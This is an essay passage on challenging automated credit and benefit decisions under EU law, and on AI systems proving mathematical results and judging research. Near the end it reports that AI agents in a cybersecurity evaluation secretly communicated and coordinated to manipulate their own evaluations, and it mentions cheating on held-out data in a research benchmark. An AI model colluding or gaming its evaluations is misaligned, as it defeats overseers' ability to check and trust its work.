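The word "solely" seems to leave a large gap, since most of the systems in this section only advise an official. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had given a bank an applicant's score, and the bank had then refused the loan. If only the refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could get little from the agency that had made the assessment. The court ruled that producing the score is an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank therefore can't escape Article 22 merely by having an employee approve whatever the score implies. It is less clear whether Article 22 applies when employees often disagree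 with the score. A lender whose staff rejected a quarter of recommendations, as the Dane County judge did, could argue that its staff were deciding for themselves.

In February 2025 the court considered what a company has to explain. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused someone a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that people are entitled to an understandable account of the procedure and principles actually used on their data. Handing over a complicated formula isn't enough. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the competing interests. The court suggested that a company might satisfy the duty by telling people how different data would have changed the result.

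Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include many that assess creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard the output and stop the system.

Awareness may not help much, since even physicians trained in AI reasoned less accurately when a model gave them wrong suggestions. Article 14 also places duties on developers but gives refused applicants no right of appeal. Under the Act, these duties were originally to apply to such systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying that date to as late as 2 December 2027, so people refused a loan or benefit in 2026 cannot count on Article 14 for protection. The Commission also proposed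 clarifying Article 22 of the GDPR so that a company could automate a decision needed for a contract even if an employee could have made it. That change would keep the right to contest the decision.

These rights can be hard to use. Lyons and colleagues review cases in which American states failed to tell people that a decision had been made about them, or how to appeal it. Going to court takes money, time and some knowledge of the law. They also describe a survey of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed after a platform removed their content. Many received no instructions on how to appeal, or no reply when they did.

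### Why an explanation may not be enough

A lender may explain why it refused a loan, but Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that the usual kinds of explanation give the applicant weak grounds for getting the decision overturned.

A person who is refused a loan can seek recourse or contest the decision. Seeking recourse means accepting that the refusal was correct and asking what she could do to be approved, such as paying off another loan. Contesting the decision means arguing that it was wrong from the start because she would have repaid. Most technical research has been about recourse, and the explanations it produces are more useful for that than for contesting a decision.

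A common type is the counterfactual explanation, which describes the smallest change that would have reversed the result. Suppose a woman with a monthly income of €2,990 is refused a loan and learns that she would have got it with €3,000. She may reasonably object that people this similar should be treated the same. If she is right, one of the two decisions is wrong, but it may be the decision to lend at €3,000 and not her refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for two other popular methods. One estimates whether each fact about the applicant raised or lowered the prediction, and the other finds a set of facts that was enough to produce the result. Each can reveal an error in a case close to the applicant's without showing an error in hers.

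Under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, telling people how different data would have changed the result may satisfy a company's duty to explain, but Freiesleben and colleagues find this kind of explanation too weak to overturn a decision.

They propose three better kinds of evidence. The most straightforward is proof that the data is wrong. In New York, a defendant with 14 points would rise to 20 if he proved that last year's warrant belonged to another man with the same name. To find such mistakes, people need to see the facts on file about them and try corrected ones in the model. New York's published scoring rules already allow this. A bank that won't reveal its formula could offer limited access to its model through a website.

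Another kind of evidence is disagreement within the Rashomon set, the models that fit the data about equally well. Arbitrary choices in training, such as the random numbers that start it, can lead these models to disagree about particular people. Suppose that a lender could have used any of 100 such models, and 70 would refuse a man while 30 would approve him. Given the facts on file, one of the two answers is correct. If it is approval, 70 models are wrong about him, and if it is refusal, 30 are. So whichever answer is correct,

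P(a randomly chosen model is wrong about him) ≥ min(0.70, 0.30) = 0.30

Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to tell people about such disagreements. The man deserves to know that his refusal depended partly on luck. But the formula doesn't show that the lender should approve him, since most of the models still produce a refusal. It is a better reason to review his application than to reverse the decision.

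The last kind is evidence that the model never considered. A student flagged by cheating software, for example, might produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, if forecasts make the best possible use of the available facts, adding more facts never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. But real reviewers don't make the best use of facts. Most of the judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied made worse decisions when they departed from the algorithm, even though they had information that the algorithm lacked. An appeal may work better than a judge's spontaneous exception, because the person appealing has to present specific evidence that someone else can check. An agency should still test whether its reviewers' changes improve decisions.

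*Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that explanations can do more if people can respond to them. In its example, a lender refuses loans to anyone who has taken a career break, because its rules treat the break as a lack of continuous employment. An applicant who learns only that the break counted against her can object that her employer encouraged her to take it for training. If she can also see the rule, she can object that it penalises people who take parental leave. The lender then needs a way to consider her objection and, if it is sound, rewrite the rule. A single letter of explanation, with no chance to ask further questions, gives her neither the rule nor a way to have her objection considered.

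Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people a right to much of the evidence they describe, because it lets people express their point of view and requires companies to correct inaccurate data. That reading can be defended, but it goes further than the two court rulings. They concede that training extra models and answering every submission would cost lenders money, but reply that a lender that can't support a proper challenge should perhaps not automate the decision.

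### Choices that only look free

Even a successful appeal depends on the person knowing what outcome she wants. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) is about decisions where she may not know yet. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit used "opting" for big decisions that transform a person, can't be undone, and leave behind the life that the person did not choose. The term doesn't refer to opting out of automated processing.

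Ji worries that AI systems can make someone appear to have made such a decision when she has drifted into it. For example, a student chooses computer science because AI makes the subject look valuable, while AI is also changing the entry-level jobs she hopes to get. She can use a ranking or a predicted chance of success to learn which path people like her tend to complete, but not what she will come to care about after several years on it. A student with well-informed parents and teachers can weigh the prediction against their advice, but one without them may have little other guidance.

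Ji therefore argues that recourse starts too late, because it tells people how to reach a goal, such as admission to a course, after a system has helped make that goal seem the sensible one. Institutions should keep records of the assumptions behind their recommendations, show people the alternatives before they commit, and give them a second chance when a recommended path fails.

The argument is philosophical and doesn't measure how often this happens. Ji acknowledges that families, schools and careers advisers also steer people into lives they did not fully choose. But the proposal about second chances is useful even to someone who doubts the rest of the argument. A student who followed bad advice may have no incorrect decision to appeal, because she made every choice herself, but she may still need a second chance.

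### When human oversight protects the system

Laws such as the AI Act rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes. Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, thinks this can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found two main problems.

The first problem is that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them. They accept bad recommendations, reject good ones and add their own biases. The second, which follows from the first, is that officials who believe a human reviewer will catch mistakes can justify adopting a system they would otherwise have to reject as unreliable or unfair. When something goes wrong, the reviewer is blamed instead of the vendor or the managers who bought the software. Danaher worried that opaque systems would deprive public decisions of legitimacy,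 whereas Green worries that a token reviewer will make a faulty system seem legitimate.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) supports human oversight but warns that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real power to do so. A clerk with two minutes per case and no access to the underlying records is in that position. So was anyone in the Dutch benefits office who was instructed to recover the full amount from a family they could see was honest.

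One reply to Green is that imperfect oversight still catches errors. The Allegheny County workers resisted some faulty scores, and the Dane County judge spared people from needless cash bail. Before removing these people because they make mistakes, a city would have to be confident that the system made fewer. But Green's argument doesn't require removing them. Before an agency uses an algorithm, he wants it to show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and to produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public should then be able to review and reject the plan. By that standard, Dane County's trial is a good example of what an agency should do, though Green would want the evidence before the system came into general use.

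Gaube and colleagues would also spread the work among several people. A radiologist can correct one faulty report, a developer can watch for a decline in accuracy over thousands of reports, and a compliance officer can order the hospital to retrain the model. This helps because the person handling a single case often can't see a pattern across many. Researchers had to compare tens of thousands of records to find the racial bias in ImpactPro, which no doctor could have detected from one patient's score.

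Appeals uncover errors that selective labels hide and that neither audits nor reviewers easily find. Good borrowers whom a lender turns away know that they were refused, and some can prove that the refusal was wrong. Appeals reveal almost nothing about wrongful approvals, because borrowers who get a loan don't appeal the decision.

An appeals office also hears from only a few of the people affected. Suppose that a lender refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly. One in ten of those 100 appeals, as does one in fifty of the other 900. The office then receives 10 justified appeals and 18 unjustified ones. If it decides all 28 correctly, 36% of the appeals succeed, which should alarm the lender, but 90 people remain wrongly refused. Most of them will stay that way unless someone works out what the 10 successful cases had in common, searches the files for similar ones and contacts those applicants.

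## Can machines take over conjecture and criticism?

An appeals office that wants to know what its ten successful cases have in common needs someone to suggest an answer and someone to test it. Until recently, people had to do both. If AI systems can propose ideas and find mistakes in them, a society might keep correcting its errors while people do less of the work.

Mathematics offers the clearest evidence, because mathematicians can usually establish whether an answer is right. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) dates the change to May 2026, when an AI system disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points. By September, two more results had followed. Anyone can check one with pen and paper, but people struggled even to read the other.

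### A counterexample that anyone can check

The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches small regions. Where it isn't zero, inputs that are close together have different outputs. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, then no two inputs share an output, however far apart they are, so the output always determines the input. When the lists contain only one number, this is easy to prove, because the map has to be a straight line such as 2x + 3.

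Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in a casual post on X that he had used the company's model Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture (Monash Lens, *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*). He credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question, according to *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026).

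The map takes three numbers x, y and z. Writing t for 1 + xy, its three outputs are

t³z + y²t(3t + 1)

y + 3xt²z + 3xy²(3t + 1)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

Try x = 1, y = −3/2 and z = 13/2. Then t = −1/2 and 3t + 1 = −1/2, and the outputs are

−13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

−3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The inputs (0, 0, −1/4) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) also give (−1/4, 0, 0), so nobody could tell from this output which of the three inputs produced it. Very close to (0, 0, 0), the outputs are roughly z, y and 2x, which gives a determinant of −2. In the full calculation of the determinant, every term containing x, y or z cancels, so it is −2 everywhere. This calculation is slow by hand but takes a computer almost no time. Ramos and colleagues confirmed the result with Isabelle, a program that checks proofs.

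Finding the map was much harder than checking it. Terence Tao (2026) notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that more than a thousand terms could have appeared in the determinant, far more than the number of adjustable coefficients, so a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to succeed.

Popper's asymmetry means that one exception is enough to refute the conjecture, so people can see that it has failed without understanding Fable or believing Anthropic.

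The formula doesn't explain why such a map exists. Mathematicians worked that out afterwards, and Tao rewrote their explanation with as few "miracles" as he could. It starts from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. For example, (w − 1)(w − 2)(w − 3) splits into a linear factor and a quadratic in three ways:

- (w − 1) and (w² − 5w + 6)
- (w − 2) and (w² − 4w + 3)
- (w − 3) and (w² − 3w + 2)

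Three different inputs therefore give the same product. But if the linear factor's root is not also a root of the quadratic, a small change to the product can't swap the roots of the two factors, so nearby inputs give different products. Tao then shows that a suitable slice of this multiplication map is the counterexample in other coordinates. He says he still lacks a fully satisfactory geometric reason for one step. He also discussed the problem with an AI chatbot and used it to confirm several calculations.

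### Certainty without understanding

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids such as water. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow could reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, announced that an internal system had proved that it can. Gamburd, a mathematician at the City University of New York, reports that some ten thousand software agents took 88 hours to produce the proof. The result was a 166-page text and 616,000 lines of code for Lean, another proof checker. When Gamburd wrote, shortly after the announcement, nobody had publicly said they had read the full text.

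The proof checker Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. To rely on the result, a mathematician has to trust Lean and read the theorem's short statement, but doesn't have to follow the proof.

Gamburd thinks this breaks with the Enlightenment. He distinguishes a demonstration, which shows someone why a statement is true, from a certificate, which makes it certain without showing anyone why. Enlightenment writers admired mathematics because it compelled agreement without appealing to authority. A reader who doubted Euclid could follow the argument back to its starting points. Gamburd argues that for three centuries, with a few contested exceptions, a mathematical result became certain only when someone understood it.

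Gamburd doesn't object to computers as such. In 1976 a computer checked nearly two thousand configurations for the four-colour theorem, but people had devised the strategy and could explain it. He also accepts that people can probably read OpenAI's proof. He fears that the next step will be proofs so long or strange that nobody could understand them in a lifetime. Developers reward a system when the checker accepts its proof, whether or not people can follow it. If mathematicians accepted such proofs, they would do so on the authority of the checker and the company that owns the system, as medieval believers accepted articles of faith. Gamburd adds "a machine that proves for me" to Kant's list of guardians who do our thinking for us.

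Mathematicians already rely on many results they have never checked. Gamburd answers that this trust is like a promissory note, because anyone with the training could ask to see the proof and check it themselves. Nobody could do this with an unreadable proof.

Comparing trust in machine-checked proofs to religious faith goes too far. OpenAI published the Lean code under an open licence, so a sceptic can run the check without the company's permission, and a rival can write a different checker. Medieval believers had no comparable way to test what the clergy told them. People would not understand an unreadable proof, but they could still look for errors in it.

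Popper held that knowledge doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind. In *Objective Knowledge* he counted tables of logarithms printed by a computer as knowledge even if nobody ever read them, as long as someone could in principle understand them. The 616,000 lines would probably meet that condition, but the unreadable proofs that Gamburd expects might not.

### What readers have made of the proof since

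Two weeks after the announcement, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quoted mathematicians who believed the proof but had learned little from it. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said it was "not written for humans".

Others were already rewriting OpenAI's manuscript. In *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, Lei and Ren (2026) give what they call a "readable and accessible version" of the first half of the construction. They claimed no original mathematics, though they added a simpler model to explain the centre of the flow. Their version of this half is longer than OpenAI's whole manuscript. A companion paper, *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026),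 covers the rest.

The construction combines rapid oscillations with a flow around an axis that speeds up without limit near a single point. On its own, the flow would need a force that also becomes infinite there. The oscillations cancel the infinite part and leave a smooth force.

On 27 November the same two mathematicians, Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren of Fudan University, published a shorter argument of their own, *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*. It eliminates three stages of the original and replaces an infinite sum of corrections with a finite assembly. In their version, the greatest speed in the fluid shortly before the breakdown at time 1 is at least

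c / (1 − t)^((1 + δ)/2)

where t is the time, c is a positive constant and δ is a positive number below 1/200. Each time the remaining time shrinks to a hundredth, this minimum grows slightly more than tenfold.

So within three months, two people had come to understand this proof. Simplifying an argument is normally good evidence of understanding it, although that evidence is weaker now that AI systems can simplify arguments too. This doesn't show that people could do the same for a proof ten times as long, or for hundreds of proofs a month.

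Readers also raised an objection about something Lean cannot check. According to Scientific American, OpenAI solved the prize problem as written, but many experts had imagined a fluid that breaks down with no outside force. A badly chosen label causes similar trouble. A checker can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but people have to decide whether the statement captures what they wanted to know. The criticism led to more work. Lei and Ren show that the force can be as small as one likes if the fluid is already moving at the start, and they report that Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster have announced a breakdown with no force.

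Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned of a different loss. He thought the answer to the problem would hardly affect weather forecasting, because engineers already know in practice what their simulations can do. He valued the problem mainly for the further advances that work on it could produce, and feared that a mostly AI-generated solution would contaminate it as a source of them. In Popper's terms, a solution is worth most when it leads to an interesting new problem. Lei and Ren have recovered some methods from the proof, but it is too early to know whether those methods will lead to further advances.

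### Whether only persons create explanations

Deutsch thinks only persons create explanations. A supporter of his view could accept everything above and still say that Fable supplied a formula while people supplied the explanation. Gamburd quotes a similar assessment from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who observed in August that the machines' successes were mostly counterexamples. Gowers was waiting for proofs whose methods are surprising at first but seem natural in hindsight.

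The Navier–Stokes proof is harder to fit into this division of labour. Lei and Ren credit OpenAI with two ideas that they use in their own proof, which is constructed differently. One keeps changes to part of the flow from spreading to the rest, and the other makes two families of oscillations cancel the unwanted force. An idea that people can reuse in a different argument is much closer to an explanation than a formula that happens to work is.

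But Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already spent years building similar solutions for simpler equations by hand, and Buckmaster insists they deserve the credit for the proof's key ideas. Gamburd therefore calls the proof a derivative of a human theory. He also describes a stricter test, proposed by the mathematician Peter Sarnak, in which a system must settle a famous conjecture without access to any existing theory. Sarnak expects the system to fail. But human mathematicians also start from existing theory, so failing this test would not show that a machine lacks something people have.

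Deutsch's claim now looks doubtful as a prediction about what machines can do, at least in mathematics. His supporters could still say that any machine that creates explanations is a person, but then the claim would be a definition, and no result could count against it.

### Choosing the next experiment

Scientists rarely have a proof checker. They test conjectures by experiment, and because experiments take time and money, much of their skill lies in choosing which to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with human experts at making this choice.

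The study used eight tasks of the kind that AI researchers work on, such as selecting data to train a language model. The person or model under test acted as the researcher and could only describe experiments and interpret the results. The same separate AI agent wrote and ran the code for everybody, so that programming skill would not decide the outcome. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours on one specialised chip.

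Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and took the best human attempt on each as the standard. They then measured how much computing a model needed to match a given score:

compute multiplier = expert's computing time / model's computing time

If an expert reaches a score after 20 hours and a model reaches it after 10, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average multiplier, 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, regardless of how much computing they used, have doubled only about every 15 months.

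The interval is wide, so Opus 5.5 could be slightly or much more efficient than the best expert attempts. The experts couldn't use AI to design or interpret their experiments, so the study doesn't show how well they would have done working with a model. Still, the models did what Popper described when they proposed a change, tested whether it worked and used the result to choose the next one.

Another AI system looked for cheating, and people confirmed each case it flagged. The most common violation was training on data reserved for checking the results, which was forbidden in every task. The system found no cheating in the official submissions of the newest models. A machine did much of the criticism, but people wrote the rules and made the final decisions.

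### Where nothing checks the answer

Jaffe and Sherburn gave the researchers their problems, which they chose for quick feedback and easily verified results. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan think that success on such tasks is little evidence of how well AI will do on other tasks. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, though they still expect capabilities to keep improving quickly.

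The gap exists because developers can let a model attempt a problem thousands of times and reward it whenever a checker accepts the answer, but they have no such signal for whether a question is worth asking. The usual tests can also hide the gap. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues point out in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that benchmarks favour tasks that people can specify precisely and grade automatically.

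*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured one open-ended skill, judging which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. It used 92 pairs and scored each judge by agreement with the verdicts of experienced researchers, who had first discussed their disagreements. Human researchers agreed with these verdicts an estimated 77% of the time and Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. Nobody knows which proposals would have succeeded, so a model with better judgment than the experts would have lost points for disagreeing with them. Stronger models have also appeared since August.

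The boundary between verifiable and unverifiable tasks may also move. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes asking 12 models from different years to reproduce the same piece of research. Detailed scoring showed steady partial progress, although the newest models seemed to have acquired the ability suddenly. The task would have looked unverifiable at first, because the earliest attempts were so poor that a checker would have had nothing to grade.

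The gap matters a great deal for predictive decision systems, because their most consequential faults tend to involve open-ended questions. A model could easily suggest that "failure to appear" is a poor label. It could also propose reminders about hearings, which a city could test in an experiment lasting some months. But no experiment can establish how many missed hearings are worth one needless night in jail. An AI system can supply arguments about that, but the people affected by the decision still have to be able to answer them.

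### Many critics with the same blind spots

An agency that can ask one AI system to criticise a decision might ask a hundred. How much this helps depends on whether their errors are independent. Törnberg (2026) warns in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* that seemingly separate agents may share the same underlying model and training data, so their agreement may be weak evidence.

Suppose that n reviewers estimate a risk and are equally accurate on average, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. Their average is then only as reliable as the average of

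n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent reviewers. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred reviewers are worth about two, and adding more will hardly help. Ten reviewers with a correlation of 0.1 are worth about five. An agency would therefore gain more from a few different models than from many copies of one. Törnberg recommends choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different families of models, and recording each judgment before the reviewers see one another's.

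Shared errors do less harm in mathematics, because a proof checker such as Lean will reject an invalid proof however many agents believe it. They are most dangerous where the only way to test an answer is to see whether other agents agree.

Agents that communicate may also work together against the people checking them. Törnberg describes an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation. They found an unauthorised channel, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and organised efforts to manipulate their own evaluations.

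AI also affects which conjectures people collectively consider. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu et al., 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But AI use was associated with a 4.63% reduction in the range of topics that scientists studied collectively and 22% less engagement between scientists.

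Some of the personal advantage may reflect the kind of scientist who takes up AI early. Much of the data also concerns older forms of machine learning. Today's agents might widen the range of topics or narrow it further. The narrowing is modest so far, but individual scientists wouldn't notice this kind of harm because each benefits from the tool. Hao and colleagues think AI draws research towards subjects with plenty of data. If so, scientists may neglect questions that require new evidence, such as why defendants miss court.

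### Asking authors to explain their work

Gamburd proposes that mathematicians not accept proofs that nobody understands. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted a milder version for 2027. Its programme committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors and reviewers may both use AI, but each submission must come with a video of an author explaining the work. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and nobody may submit more than five.

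The rule allows a machine to find the result and requires only that a person be able to explain it. This preserves much of what Gamburd wants without forbidding useful tools. It also gives other researchers someone to question, and an author who can't answer will look foolish in public.

A video is a fairly weak test, though, because an author can rehearse an explanation that an AI wrote, and viewers can't interrupt. Live questioning would reveal more, but it would take a lot of experts' time. The two previous conferences drew about 800 submissions each, and by November the public list for 2027 had 1,665.
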